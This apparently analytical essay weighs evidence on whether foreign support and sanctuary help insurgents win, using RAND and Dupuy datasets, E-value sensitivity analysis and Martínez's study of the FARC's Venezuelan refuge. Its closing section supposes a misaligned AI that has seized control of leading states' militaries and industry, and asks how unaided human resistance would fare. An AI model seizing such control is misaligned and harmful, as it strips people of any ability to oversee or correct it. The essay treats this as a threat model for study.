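*Civil War Termination* (2013) examined 30 randomly selected cases and found fairly strong support for the idea that changes in foreign intervention often end wars by shifting the military balance. It also found that rebels had taken power in about one in four wars for control of the central government since 1955. Foreign support can prolong a war while both sides keep their sponsors, and can help end it when one sponsor leaves or greatly increases its aid.

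The claim that sponsors choose struggling rebels is hard to combine with the claim that support prolongs wars but seldom helps rebels win. Among the ended insurgencies in RAND's data, supported rebels won 42 percentage points more often than unsupported ones. If sponsors had chosen groups with worse prospects, support would have had to raise the chance of victory by more than 42 points to produce that gap. If support seldom helps rebels win, the most obvious explanation for the gap is that sponsors chose groups with better prospects. The evidence that support prolongs wars is strongest where sponsors oppose each other, and it does not depend on sponsors preferring weak rebels.

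## How strong selection would have to be to explain the finding

Selection can only explain the gap in win rates if the gap is real, and one large count of postwar insurgencies found almost none. The Dupuy Institute collected 109 cases of insurgency, intervention and peacekeeping since the Second World War for the U.S. Army and other American agencies, and analyzed 83 of them. In *Third-Party Insurgencies*, Christopher Lawrence, the institute's director, gives these results:

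| Outside support for the rebels | Rebel win | No clear victor | Government win | Rebels' share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly indigenous | 7 | 5 | 11 | 30% |
| Some | 18 | 6 | 20 | 41% |
| Considerable | 5 | 0 | 9 | 36% |

Two more cases, both government victories, did not fit these categories. Lawrence found no correlation between outside support and the outcome. If anything, rebels with considerable outside support lost more often than mainly indigenous ones (64% versus 48%), though chance alone would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time.

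### Why two counts of similar wars disagree

The two datasets show fairly similar win rates for rebels who had help. In RAND's data, rebels with support from a state or anyone else abroad won 25 of 56 concluded cases (45%). In Lawrence's, rebels with some or considerable support won 23 of 58 (40%). Almost all of the difference is in the results for the other rebels, who won 1 of 17 wars (6%) in RAND's data and 7 of 23 (30%) in Lawrence's.

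The definition of support could explain much of this. RAND's 17 groups had no outside support, while Lawrence's "mainly indigenous" category allows a little. Suppose six of RAND's supported winners had so little foreign help that Lawrence would call them mainly indigenous. Moving them would give RAND 7 wins in 23 (30%) for unsupported rebels and 19 in 50 (38%) for the others, almost the same as Lawrence's figures. Some losers would presumably move too, so matching Lawrence fully would take more than six changes, but the example shows that a few judgments about how to classify groups can turn a very large gap into a small one.

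Both counts could also be right. RAND compares insurgents who got some help with those who got none, while Lawrence mostly compares more help with less. If a few rifles and a safe place to sleep give insurgents a chance of winning that they would otherwise not have, and further aid adds little, RAND would find a large gap and Lawrence a small one.

Lawrence may also have found no correlation because 21 of the 83 cases are peacekeeping operations and interventions. The result of a peacekeeping mission may have little to do with who armed the rebels, so including these cases would blur any real pattern. But Lawrence found no correlation in the 62 cases that were clearly insurgencies either, or in the 36 fought against foreign forces. Leaving out the other 21 cases therefore does not restore RAND's result, although a real difference is harder to detect with fewer cases.

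Differences in judging who won probably matter less. Rebels won 36% of the wars in each list. The Dupuy list has more government victories, 42 against RAND's 28, but the Dupuy Institute's *Insurgencies, Civil Conflicts, And Messy Endings* (2017) reports that about a third of those victories failed to bring stability or did not last. Counting those 14 or so as mixed results would leave about 28 government victories, as in RAND's list, and would not change how often rebels won.

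Finding no correlation is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because Lawrence's data cover so few wars. Supported rebels won 9 percentage points more often than mainly indigenous ones, but the margin of error runs from 13 points less often to 32 points more often. That range includes the 30-point gap RAND found for sanctuary, though Lawrence's table does not measure sanctuary separately. It excludes RAND's 39-point gap between rebels with any outside support and rebels with none.

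The correlation is therefore less certain than RAND's figures alone suggest. Lyall and Wilson's much larger set of wars still supports it, and it held there after many adjustments. The Dupuy result is mainly evidence against the idea that more foreign support reliably means more rebel victories.

### The risk ratio and its margin of error

RAND's sanctuary figures are the easiest to test for selection. Rebels with sanctuary won 23 of 52 ended cases (44.2%), and rebels without it won 3 of 21 (14.3%). Rebels with sanctuary therefore won about three times as often (a risk ratio of 3.1).

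A few wars going the other way could have changed this ratio a great deal. Statisticians usually measure this uncertainty on the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is:

√(1/23 − 1/52 + 1/3 − 1/21) = 0.557

The largest term by far is 1/3, because only three rebel groups without sanctuary won. The 95% interval, a range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 1.04, where sheltered rebels win hardly more often than others, to 9.2, where they win about nine times as often. If one more group without sanctuary had won, the ratio would be 2.3 and the interval would start at 0.91, so it would include a ratio of 1, which means no difference.

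### What a hidden confounder would have to do

The interval accounts only for chance. To address confounding, VanderWeele and Ding (2017) propose the E-value in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*. Here, it is the smallest association that an unmeasured confounder would need with both sanctuary and victory to explain the whole result.

The method begins with two quantities. Suppose the confounder is some advantage that a rebel group either has or lacks. Let *a* be how many times likelier a group with the advantage is to win, and *b* how many times more common the advantage is among sheltered groups than among others. The most that such a confounder could inflate the risk ratio is:

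largest bias = *ab* ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1)

If the advantage doubled a group's chance of winning and were twice as common among sheltered groups, it could produce a risk ratio of at most 4 ÷ 3, or 1.33. That is far below 3.1. To find the E-value, set *a* and *b* equal to each other and ask how large they must be for the bias to match the observed ratio *R*. Solving the equation gives:

E-value = *R* + √(*R* × (*R* − 1))

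For sanctuary, the E-value is 3.096 + √(3.096 × 2.096), or about 5.6. To explain the finding fully, a single confounder would have to make victory 5.6 times as likely and be 5.6 times as common among groups with sanctuary as among those without. If one of these associations were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

Even then, the confounder would explain the result only in the most favorable circumstances. Every sheltered group would need to have the advantage, compared with 18% of the others. Groups with the advantage would have to win 44% of their wars, and groups without it 8%. Sheltered rebels would then win 44% of the time and the others 14%, even if sanctuary had no effect. If some sheltered groups lacked the advantage, the associations would have to be even stronger.

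VanderWeele and Ding recommend repeating the calculation for the end of the interval nearest to no effect, which here is the lower limit of 1.04. Its E-value is only 1.2. An advantage that made victory 1.2 times as likely and was 1.2 times as common among sheltered groups could extend the interval to include no effect. Almost any difference between the two sets of rebels could be that large. The E-value is low because there are so few wars, and it is not evidence that such a confounder exists.

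Their medical examples offer a comparison. In one study, infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as infants fed only breast milk. The E-values were 7.2 for the estimate and 3.0 for the confidence limit, which VanderWeele and Ding consider reasonably strong evidence of causation. For breastfeeding and childhood leukemia, the E-values were 1.8 and 1.4, and they think a confounder of strength 1.4 is quite plausible. For RAND's sanctuary result, the E-value for the estimate is closer to the one in the respiratory study, but the E-value for the limit is below the one in the leukemia example.

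The same calculation for other comparisons gives very different answers:

| Comparison | Rebel wins | Risk ratio (95% interval) | E-value for the estimate | E-value for the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND: sanctuary against none | 23 of 52; 3 of 21 | 3.1 (1.04 to 9.2) | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| RAND: state support against no outside support | 21 of 44; 1 of 17 | 8.1 (1.2 to 56) | 15.7 | 1.6 |
| The same, with the text's three wins in 18 | 21 of 44; 3 of 18 | 2.9 (0.97 to 8.4) | 5.2 | 1 |
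| Lawrence: some or considerable support against mainly indigenous | 23 of 58; 7 of 23 | 1.3 (0.65 to 2.6) | 1.9 | 1 |

An E-value of 1 means that no confounder is needed to explain the result, because the interval already includes no effect. The effect of state support looks almost impossible to explain away if there was only one unsupported victory, but raising that count to three cuts the E-value by two-thirds. Disputes over how to classify a few wars therefore matter as much as any hidden difference between supported and unsupported insurgents.

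### How unequal the two sets of rebels would have to be

Suppose rebel groups are either strong or weak, and that strong groups win 55% of their wars and weak ones 5%, with or without sanctuary. Selection alone would then reproduce RAND's result if about 78% of sheltered groups (41 of 52) and 19% of the others (4 of 21) were strong. The sheltered groups would win about 23 wars in total and the others about 3.

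The arithmetic is simple:

gap from selection = difference in the share of strong groups × difference in win rates between strong and weak groups

If strong groups win 50 points more often than weak ones, the share of strong groups has to be 60 points higher among sheltered groups than among others to produce a 30-point gap. If strong groups win only 40 points more often, the share has to be 75 points higher. If they win 25 points more often, selection on strength could not produce the whole gap even if every sheltered group were strong and every other group weak.

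Rebels' strength relative to the government seems to matter a great deal for victory. In data on civil conflicts since 1945, compared with rebels weaker than the government, those about as strong had 3.6 times the odds of winning at any given time, and those who were stronger had about 11 times the odds. The Dupuy Institute also found that outcomes closely followed the ratio of government troops to insurgents. Governments with more than ten troops per insurgent nearly always won, while those with two or fewer usually lost.

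But rebels as strong as the government are too rare to explain the gap, making up only about a tenth of the observations in the same civil-conflict data. Suppose a tenth of RAND's 73 groups, or about seven, were that strong, and that all seven had sanctuary and won. If the other 45 sheltered groups won at the same 14% rate as groups without sanctuary, sheltered rebels would have won about 13 of 52 wars, or 26%, well short of 44%. *It Takes Two* found that strong rebels tend to fight short wars, so they contribute fewer years to the data, and their true share of groups is probably somewhat higher than a tenth.

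The calculation with two classes requires 45 of the 73 groups to be strong. "Strong" would then mean something like "better than the weaker third of rebels", and it is hard to believe that such an ordinary advantage multiplies the chance of victory by 11. RAND's own ratings of military competence barely predict victory. RAND also compared the number of fighters on each side but left this out of its published regression, and it says it omitted variables with little explanatory power. This suggests that troop numbers explained little, which conflicts with the Dupuy finding, but the evidence from RAND's data is weak because estimates of rebel numbers are so poor.

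Strong groups would also have to be about four times as common among sheltered rebels as among the rest. A difference that large is unlikely, because Salehyan and colleagues found that sponsors favor rebels of middling strength over the strongest. If 60% of sheltered groups and 40% of the others were strong, which is more plausible, the resulting gap would be 10 points, a third of RAND's.

Selection on rebel strength could therefore explain a substantial part of the correlation, but probably not all of it. In the Dupuy data, relative numbers predict victory, so if sponsors generally chose rebels who were strong in numbers, supported rebels should have won clearly more often even if support were useless. The small difference in win rates between supported and unsupported rebels is a problem for both sides of this argument. It suggests either that sponsors chose rebels for other reasons, or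 that they preferred outnumbered rebels and their help made up for the disadvantage.

### Confounders other than strength

The strongest candidate confounder in RAND's data is the government's unpopularity. Rebels won 23 of the 42 ended cases against unpopular governments (55%) and 3 of the 31 against other governments (10%). The ratio of 5.7 is about as strong an association with victory as the E-value requires. A neighbour might also be more willing to shelter rebels fighting an unpopular government.

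But unpopularity could explain the whole sanctuary gap only if about 40 of the 52 sheltered groups, and just 2 of the 21 others, had fought unpopular governments. Rebellions generally begin where many people dislike the government, so it would be surprising if nearly all the rebels without sanctuary had fought popular governments. The ratio of 5.7 is probably too high, both because RAND's researchers knew how the wars had ended and because a government tends to become unpopular when it is losing a war.

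RAND's regression adjusts for the government's popularity and for state support, which often comes from the country providing sanctuary. After these adjustments, voluntary sanctuary moved the outcome an estimated 0.51 points toward the rebels on a three-point scale, compared with no sanctuary. The estimate was about twice its standard error, just short of statistical significance.

The rebels' cause is another possible confounder. According to Small Wars Journal, Lawrence found that insurgencies with a broad appeal such as nationalism nearly always succeeded, while those with limited political goals or an ideology usually failed. Similarly, in RAND's data, rebels seeking majority rule or independence from an empire won eight of the nine cases that had ended, all except the Mau Mau in Kenya. Many foreign governments sympathized with these movements, and colonial powers were giving up their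 empires anyway.

This can account for only part of the gap. The distortion would be greatest if all eight of these winners had sanctuary and the Mau Mau did not. In that case, without the nine cases, rebels with sanctuary would have won 15 of 44 wars (34%) and the others 3 of 20 (15%). The gap would fall from 30 points to 19.

Several confounders could also combine. Strong rebels with a popular cause who face a hated government have much better prospects than rebels with only one of these advantages, and they may also obtain a refuge more easily. The E-value applies to any combination of confounders, so it does not rule out a combined effect. But the advantages overlap, so adding up the largest possible effect of each would count some victories more than once.

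### The groups that never reach the datasets

Most armed groups never fight a war large enough for these studies to include. Of the 1,274 conflicts that Rubin and Malone analyzed, 260 reached 25 battle deaths in a year and only 78 reached 1,000. RAND's threshold of 1,000 deaths over a whole war falls between the two, so a study like RAND's probably leaves out at least four in five armed groups.

Foreign support affects which groups remain. About half of Rubin and Malone's sponsored groups reached the lower threshold, compared with a tenth of the others. Balcells and Kalyvas (2017) argue in *Does Warfare Matter* that during the Cold War, superpower aid enabled weak rebels to fight governments they could not otherwise have challenged. After the aid stopped, many of these wars could not continue.

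Aid can therefore bring weak groups into a dataset that would otherwise exclude them. Suppose there are 200 supported and 200 unsupported groups, and half of each are strong. Without support, 40% of strong groups and 5% of weak ones survive long enough to fight a large war. With support, 80% of strong groups and 40% of weak ones do. Once a large war begins, strong groups win 50% of the time and weak ones 20%, whether or not they have support.

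| | Strong groups in the dataset | Weak groups in the dataset | Wins | Share of wins in the dataset | Share of all 200 groups that win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 80 | 40 | 48 | 40% | 24% |
| Unsupported | 40 | 5 | 21 | 47% | 10.5% |

Support has more than doubled the number of rebel victories, yet supported groups do worse in the dataset. This kind of bias cannot explain the gap that RAND found.

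Sponsorship does not guarantee that a group will grow, however. The Abu Nidal Organization, a Palestinian group, had help from Egypt, Iraq and Libya but never fought a civil war.

Rubin and Malone's results give a rough idea of how much selection contributes to which groups grow. Sponsorship alone reduces their model's deviance by about 200, assuming that about a fifth of the groups used to fit the models reached civil war, as in the full data. It reduces deviance by about 90 once the model includes the groups' other traits and surroundings. A little over half of the information that sponsorship provides about the risk of civil war therefore overlaps with those variables, but this does not mean that selection accounts for half of the effect.

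Leaving out wars that rebels won without sanctuary can also bias the comparison the other way. RAND excluded 51 conflicts, including the one in which the National Resistance Army took power in Uganda in 1986 after fighting almost entirely from inside the country. Adding it as a victory without sanctuary would reduce the lower limit of the interval for the risk ratio from 1.04 to 0.95, so the interval would include no effect. RAND also excluded the partisan wars against Soviet rule in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania after the Second World War. Adding those three as defeats without sanctuary would raise the lower limit again, to 1.07.

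### Measuring strength too late

Controlling for rebels' strength removes the selection effect only if the measurement predates the support. A late measurement can hide everything the support achieved.

Suppose 200 rebel groups start out identical and half receive support. Of the supported groups, 60 become strong, compared with 20 of the others. Strong groups win 50% of their wars and weak ones 10%.

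| | Become strong | Stay weak | Wins by strong groups | Wins by weak groups | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 supported groups | 60 | 40 | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| 100 unsupported groups | 20 | 80 | 10 | 8 | 18 |

Support has raised the chance of winning by 16 points by making more groups strong. Strong groups win half their wars and weak groups win a tenth, with or without support, so a researcher who controlled for strength at the end of the war would wrongly conclude that support had no effect.

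In practice the error could be even larger. An unsupported group that grew strong probably had an unusually good leader or a very loyal population. When it is compared with a group that became equally strong on foreign weapons, these unmeasured advantages can make useful support look harmful.

The available measures of strength often describe groups after foreign support may already have strengthened them. RAND recorded each group's peak number of fighters, which a sponsor's money may have helped it reach. RAND's ratings of competence and Rubin and Malone's record of political wings have the same weakness.

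Estimates of group size are also unreliable. When UNITA's war ended in 2002 and the Angolan government offered its fighters a paid amnesty, far more people came forward than earlier estimates had suggested. Controlling for such a poor measure removes only part of the difference in strength between supported and unsupported groups. An analysis that uses late and inaccurate figures can therefore leave in some of the selection effect while removing some of the real effect of support. Neither error can be measured without a record of what each group could do before its sponsor arrived.

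## Evidence from support that began or ended for outside reasons

Researchers seldom know how strong a rebel group was before its sponsor arrived, but they often know whether the sponsor left. RAND recorded which groups lost their state support during the war. These are the results for the ended cases:

| | Rebel win | Mixed result | Government win | Share of wars that the rebels won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
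| State support lasted | 19 | 5 | 3 | 70% |
| State support stopped | 2 | 7 | 8 | 12% |
| No outside support at any time | 1 | 4 | 12 | 6% |

There are two good reasons not to conclude that getting the rebels' sponsor to leave would reduce their chance of victory by almost 60 percentage points.

One problem is reverse causation, since sponsors often withdraw because the rebels are already losing. In *Civil War Termination*, Fearon and Laitin suggest that this is a bigger problem for withdrawals than for new support, since few states will support rebels who would win anyway.

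The other is that rebels who win quickly give their sponsors little time to leave. In Fearon and Laitin's data on civil wars since 1955, the median rebel victory took three years, the median government victory five, and the median compromise eight and a half. If RAND's supported rebels had fought wars of these lengths, and every sponsor had a 10% chance of leaving each year regardless of how the war was going, about 17 of the 44 groups would have lost their sponsor, as 17 actually did. Those 17 would have won 33% of their wars and the rest 57%, even if losing a sponsor had no effect on the outcome.

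On these assumptions, the length of the wars explains 24 of the 59 points. Nearly six of the groups that lost a sponsor should have won, but only two did, so the rest of the gap amounts to about four wars. A few sponsors abandoning rebels who were going to lose anyway would be enough to explain that. A better test needs sponsors who began or ended their support for reasons unrelated to the rebels' chances of winning.

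### Chávez and the FARC

Hugo Chávez, who had led a failed coup in 1992, won Venezuela's 1998 presidential election with 56% of the vote after years of low growth, high inflation and rising unemployment. He took office in 1999. His victory had little to do with the war in neighbouring Colombia, but it changed Venezuela's policy towards that war. The previous president had created a military unit to fight Colombian guerrillas on Venezuelan soil. Chávez declared Venezuela neutral and openly sympathised with the two main guerrilla groups, the FARC and the smaller ELN.

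Martínez used this change to estimate how much a refuge in Venezuela helped the FARC. Venezuela denied having guerrilla camps on its territory, so Martínez looked for their effects in Colombia. The FARC's rifles, machine guns and mortars had a range of no more than five or six kilometres, and its fighters mostly travelled on foot, so a refuge across the border should have helped them mainly near the border.

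The main data cover 1,099 Colombian municipalities from 1993 to 2008. For each year, Martínez added up 21 kinds of FARC activity, such as ambushes, kidnappings and road blocks, and divided the total by the population. He compared each municipality with itself before and after 1999, then tested whether the change was larger close to Venezuela. Comparing a place with itself removes the effect of anything permanent, such as mountains or an oilfield. Martínez also adjusted for events that affected a whole region in a given year, and allowed the effects of poverty, coca growing and other local conditions to change over time.

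The paper's introduction describes the result as a rise of 0.32 standard deviations in municipalities within 100 km of the border. This is misleading, because the estimate applies only right at the border and shrinks by about 0.05 for every 10 km inland. The main estimates imply these changes:

| Distance from Venezuela | Change in FARC activity after 1999 (standard deviations) | Change in yearly events per 10,000 people |
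|---|---|---|
| At the border | +0.33 | +1.4 |
| 27 km, the average for municipalities on the border | +0.18 | +0.8 |
| 53 km, the average for all municipalities within 100 km | +0.05 | +0.2 |

The national average was 1.15 events a year per 10,000 people, so the increase was very large at the border itself but fairly small for the average municipality within 100 km. Martínez also grouped the municipalities without using exact distances, and found a rise of 0.18 in those touching the border and no clear change in the next ones inland. The 0.18 estimate is only marginally significant, but a second dataset on guerrilla attacks, massacres and political kidnappings shows a larger and clearer increase.

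Martínez later published the research as *Transnational insurgents* (2017), which again finds that FARC activity rose disproportionately next to the border after Chávez took office. It also finds that the municipalities most exposed to the refuge collected less local tax and had lower school enrolment. The figures in the table come from the 2013 working paper, so they are less certain than the direction of the effect.

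### Other explanations for the rise

Two other changes in Colombia around 1999 could each have driven the FARC out of the interior and towards the border. Right-wing paramilitary groups, which had united in 1997 to fight the guerrillas, were expanding rapidly, and the United States was greatly increasing its military aid to the government. Martínez adjusted for paramilitary activity and the army's operations, and the estimates barely changed. Adjusting for Venezuela's growth, inflation, oil exports and government spending also made little difference to the main FARC estimate.

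If the increase came from some slow change along the border, it should have begun before Chávez. The estimates for 1995–96 and 1997–98 are 0.05 and 0.12, neither statistically distinguishable from zero, compared with 0.45 under Chávez in the same analysis. Activity may already have been rising slightly before him. FARC activity did not rise similarly near Ecuador, where Chávez had no power.

Martínez compared the FARC with the ELN and the paramilitaries to test whether Venezuela had welcomed the FARC or had lost control of its border. An unguarded border should have helped all three groups. ELN activity at the border did not clearly rise after 1999, and the two datasets disagree about whether paramilitary activity there rose or fell. Martínez concludes that the Chávez government probably collaborated with the FARC. His doctoral thesis, *Essays on the political economy of development* (2016),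 similarly attributes the increase mainly to the FARC.

The paramilitary result is easy to explain, since Chávez did not want to help a right-wing militia. The ELN result is harder to explain because Chávez sympathized with the ELN too. Much of its activity was already near Venezuela before 1999, so it may have had less to gain from a friendlier host. If so, its lack of growth is not evidence that the border was well guarded. According to the University of Chicago's *Regional support for rebel groups can increase violence, study shows*, a summary of the 2017 article, Martínez also thinks that weakening border security contributed to the guerrillas' success. The FARC's refuge may therefore have come partly from Chávez's deliberate help and partly from neglect of the border.

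FARC activity increased in the parts of Colombia bordering Venezuelan states whose governors opposed Chávez, but not in those bordering states run by his allies. Martínez suggests that Chávez may have let the guerrillas settle where they would trouble his opponents. Control of these Venezuelan states changed several times through elections. The fighting in Colombia is unlikely to have decided who governed them, unless the guerrillas' presence turned voters against Chávez's party. This makes it more likely that Venezuelan politics determined where the FARC had a refuge.

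Although Chávez's election was independent of the Colombian war, his later decisions may have depended on it. Research that Martínez cites suggests Chávez took the guerrillas seriously as allies only in 2002, when a coup nearly removed him and he began to fear an American-led invasion. The FARC was then at its peak, with about 18,000 fighters, and a weak group would have been little use against an invasion. Martínez's method deals with this problem fairly well by counting every year from 1999 as a year of possible support, regardless of when the help began.

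The method has more trouble distinguishing new attacks from attacks that moved. If the FARC moved a unit from the interior to the border to use the refuge, attacks would rise at the border and fall in the interior, and the comparison would count both changes as an effect of sanctuary. The FARC would make such a move only if it gained something, but the total amount of fighting might stay the same.

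### Decline in the rest of Colombia

The FARC was losing the wider war for most of this period. According to Colombian government figures reported by RAND, its membership fell from 17,000 in 2001 to 8,000 in 2007, while the army and police grew from 279,000 to 415,000 between 2000 and 2009. Kidnappings fell by 90% between 2000 and 2007, and the territory under FARC control shrank by a fifth. Guerrillas with 15 or 20 years of experience were deserting. The government had an interest in publishing such numbers, but FARC activity also fell between 2002 and 2008 in Martínez's data. Five of the group's seven top leaders died during these years.

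The Colombian government also had a foreign sponsor. The United States gave it at least $4.9 billion in military support under Plan Colombia, which began at about the same time as Chávez's presidency. By 2010, according to press reports, the FARC had about 1,500 members in 28 camps inside Venezuela. Even if that is right, most of its fighters were still in Colombia, facing an army that was growing and improving.

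The refuge seems to have made the FARC more active near the border without giving it any prospect of taking power. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that sanctuary decides insurgencies by itself. Sanctuary may still have affected the outcome, because the FARC might have collapsed sooner without it. The war lasted until a peace agreement in 2016, which Venezuela helped to negotiate.

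The FARC also depended on sponsors less than most supported rebels do. According to one estimate that Martínez cites, 48% of its income came from drugs, 36% from extortion, and most of the rest from kidnapping and cattle theft. Because the FARC had its own money, a friendly neighbour mainly provided a place to hide. A group that relied on its host for weapons and wages might have gained much more.

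### Thirty wars chosen at random

Fearon and Laitin studied why civil wars end. They think these wars are hard to settle because neither side can trust the other to share power, and whoever loses a struggle inside a joint government may be killed or imprisoned. Both sides therefore fight on until something changes the balance of power, such as a foreign state joining or leaving the war.

In their model, each year brings some chance *g* of a change that lets the government win, and some chance *r* of a change that lets the rebels win:

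average length of the war = 1 ÷ (*g* + *r*)

If both chances are 5% a year, the war lasts ten years on average. This can be true whether foreign states are arming both sides or neither. Fearon and Laitin therefore expect changes in support to predict the end of a war better than the amount of support does.

To test this, they wrote short histories of every war on a standard list and chose 30 at random for closer study. Random choice prevented them from picking the wars that best fitted their theory. Of the 23 that had ended, they judged that a change in foreign support had helped to end 15:

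| What changed | Wars | Rebels won power or autonomy | Power-sharing | Government won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government lost support | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The rebels gained support | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The rebels lost support | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| The government gained support | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The government gained support and the rebels lost it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both sides lost support | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

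The change favoured one side in 14 of these wars, and that side never lost. The government won all seven wars in which the change favoured it, though the rebels got minor concessions in two. The rebels succeeded in five of the seven wars in which the change favoured them, and the other two ended in power-sharing deals.

Hindsight probably explains some of this pattern. A historian who knows that a government fell in 1991 will look for something that went wrong shortly before, and a lost sponsor is an obvious candidate. If the same government had lost a different sponsor in 1980 and carried on fighting, the histories might not mention it. Fearon and Laitin acknowledge that they may have missed changes in support that had no effect. Without those cases, the study can show how often a change in support preceded the end of a war, but it can't establish how often such changes caused wars to end.

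The proportion may also be too high. A research assistant, Jennifer Bernal, read the histories of all the ended wars on the list, not only those in the random sample, and judged that changes in foreign support had significantly influenced 35% of the endings. Bernal counted 50% in the random sample, so the sample seems to overrepresent such wars. Bernal and the authors agreed on 19 of 22 wars. One disagreement was over Cuba, where only Bernal thought the loss of American support had let Castro win.

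### Which changes were independent of the war

Sponsors may react to the fighting, so Fearon and Laitin asked why each sponsor had acted. For wars still going on, they asked why states had kept up their support. Including those wars, they judged the sponsors' reasons to be independent of the war in 14 of 23 cases in one part of the paper and 16 of 23 in another. Either figure would mean that most foreign support in these wars changed or continued for outside reasons.

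Some of these judgments are generous. Fearon and Laitin treat the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 as independent because the Soviet Union was protecting its Cold War reputation. But it sent its main force only after Hungary had left the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, and it would have had no reason to invade if the uprising had already failed. American protection for the Iraqi Kurds increased after Iraq's army moved into Kurdistan in 1996, which also looks like a response to the course of the war. Fearon and Laitin only surmise that Eritrea stopped helping Ethiopia's Oromo rebels after it made peace with the Ethiopian government in 2000.

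On a stricter reading, about five of the 15 changes are reasonably independent:

| War | Why the support changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| North Yemen | Egypt withdrew its troops from the government's side after its 1967 war with Israel | Power-sharing |
| Laos | The United States abandoned its local allies after negotiating with North Vietnam in 1973 | The communist Pathet Lao took power |
| Eritrea | The Soviet Union cut its aid to Ethiopia's government in 1989 | Eritrea became independent |
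| Mozambique | South Africa dropped the Renamo rebels as apartheid ended | The government stayed in power and made concessions |
| Nagorno-Karabakh | The Soviet Union broke up, and Armenia and Russia helped the Armenian rebels in Azerbaijan | The rebels won control of the territory |

In three of the five cases, the side that lost support was fighting the rebels. These three are good evidence that governments and their allies can depend on foreign help, but they provide little evidence about whether rebels do. Only Mozambique and Nagorno-Karabakh involve a change in support for the rebels themselves.

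Mozambique is the better of the two cases. South Africa stopped aiding Renamo mostly for domestic reasons, as its white government was negotiating an end to its own rule. Western governments were also pressing it to abandon the group. Renamo was not obviously failing, and most experts on the region say it had considerable support among civilians. After the aid ended, Renamo's leaders accepted a settlement in 1992 and turned it into a political party. This suggests that Renamo could not continue the war without a sponsor, although it could compete in an election.

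The collapse of the Soviet Union gave the rebels in Nagorno-Karabakh an independent Armenia as a sponsor and turned Russia from an opponent into a supporter, but it also left Azerbaijan with a new and badly led army. During an offensive in the winter of 1993, thousands of Azerbaijani soldiers died in the mountain passes, some of them from cold, after their officers abandoned them. The rebels might have done well against such an army with much less foreign support.

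### The end of the Cold War

Three of these five changes came from the end of the Cold War or the end of apartheid, which happened at about the same time. Between 1989 and 1991 the Soviet Union cut back its foreign aid and then dissolved, and the United States lost much of its interest in arming anti-communist rebels. Because no single insurgency caused this shift and it affected dozens of clients at once, it may be the closest thing to an experiment in the history of foreign support.

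Governments and rebels both lost their sponsors. If support matters, rebels who lost theirs should have done worse, and rebels whose opponents lost theirs should have done better. These effects could cancel out in an average over all wars, so it is more useful to compare the two kinds of war, as in Mozambique and Ethiopia. In Mozambique, the rebel group Renamo lost its sponsor and settled. Ethiopia's government lost its main sponsor, the Soviet Union, tried to replace it through a secret deal with Israel, and fell two years after the Soviet cuts.

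The Tigrayan rebels in Ethiopia, like Castro's in Cuba, had little or no foreign support and defeated a government that had recently lost its foreign backing. Comparing only supported and unsupported rebels would leave out the government's loss.

South Africa and the United States had stopped helping UNITA by the early 1990s, but its leader, Jonas Savimbi, continued the war in Angola until 2002, largely by selling diamonds. In Burma, the United States lost interest in the ethnic rebels it had supported against communism, and by the mid-1990s nearly all of them had made deals with the government. This was partly because the military regime that took over in 1988 fought better than its predecessors and let many groups keep their weapons and stay in the opium trade.

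Rebels as a whole did not do worse after superpower support ended. Fearon and Laitin found that separatist rebels did markedly better, mainly because more governments agreed to regional self-rule. Eight of the 11 such agreements they list came after 1991. This counts against the simplest version of the causal view, in which less support for rebels means less success. But the early 1990s also brought more international peacemaking, several new states with weak armies, and governments that could no longer rely on a superpower to rescue them. Any of these could have helped separatists enough to hide the effect of losing a sponsor.

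### Greece, the Kurds and Iran's allies

Two older withdrawals of support look more decisive. Yugoslavia closed its border to Greece's communist rebels in July 1949 because they had sided with the Soviet Union against it, and the rebellion was over by the end of the year. However, the Greek army had already doubled in size and put the rebels on the defensive. Iran stopped supporting the Iraqi Kurds in March 1975 in exchange for a favourable border settlement with Iraq, and their revolt collapsed within weeks.

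The fall of Syria's government in December 2024 is a more recent disruption, but it is harder to use as evidence. It cut the land route by which Iran had supplied Hezbollah in Lebanon. Hezbollah had sent its own fighters to keep that government in power, and its heavy losses against Israel in the preceding months were one reason the Syrian army had so little help when the rebels attacked. The loss of the supply route was therefore partly a result of Hezbollah's weakness, as well as a cause of it.

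### Why these cases say little about victory

A natural experiment like Martínez's covers more than a thousand municipalities but only one war, with one outcome. It can measure where the FARC attacked, but not how often a group like the FARC would win with or without a refuge. It also misses any help that was equally useful everywhere. If Venezuela had sent weapons that strengthened every FARC unit in Colombia equally, the difference between the border and the interior would not have changed, and the estimated effect would have been zero.

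Measuring an effect on victory requires many wars in which support changed for outside reasons. Suppose support raises the rebels' chance of winning from 15% to 35%, which would be a very large effect. A researcher would need about 145 wars, half with support and half without, to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance. RAND's full list has 73 insurgencies that have ended, and Fearon and Laitin's random sample has perhaps five independent changes in support.

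Most of the clearest cases are also withdrawals of support, and losing a sponsor is different from never having had one. Renamo had never had to survive on its own, because Rhodesia set it up and South Africa later took over its funding. The Greek communists had given up guerrilla tactics to hold ground in the mountains, which required steady supplies through Yugoslavia, and they had little time to change back when the border closed. A movement that expects no help can avoid depending on it by staying small and scattered, or by finding its own money, as the FARC did. Sudden withdrawals therefore show how badly a dependent group can suffer, but they probably exaggerate how much a sponsor would help a group that had planned to fight alone.

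## What this implies for resistance to a dominant AI with no foreign backer

Suppose a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, has gained control of the leading states' armed forces and industry. Some people fight it, but no independent government remains that could arm or shelter them. In RAND's tables, insurgents with no outside support won 1 of 17 wars that had ended. How well that record predicts this resistance's chances depends on why those insurgents lost.

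No published study appears to have applied the evidence on insurgencies to human resistance against a dominant AI. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* comes closest. It applies research on the causes of war to conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human ability, and it considers guerrilla war, but with the AI systems as guerrillas fighting human governments. Any forecast about a human resistance is therefore an inference from wars between humans.

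### Who thinks an AI could reach this position

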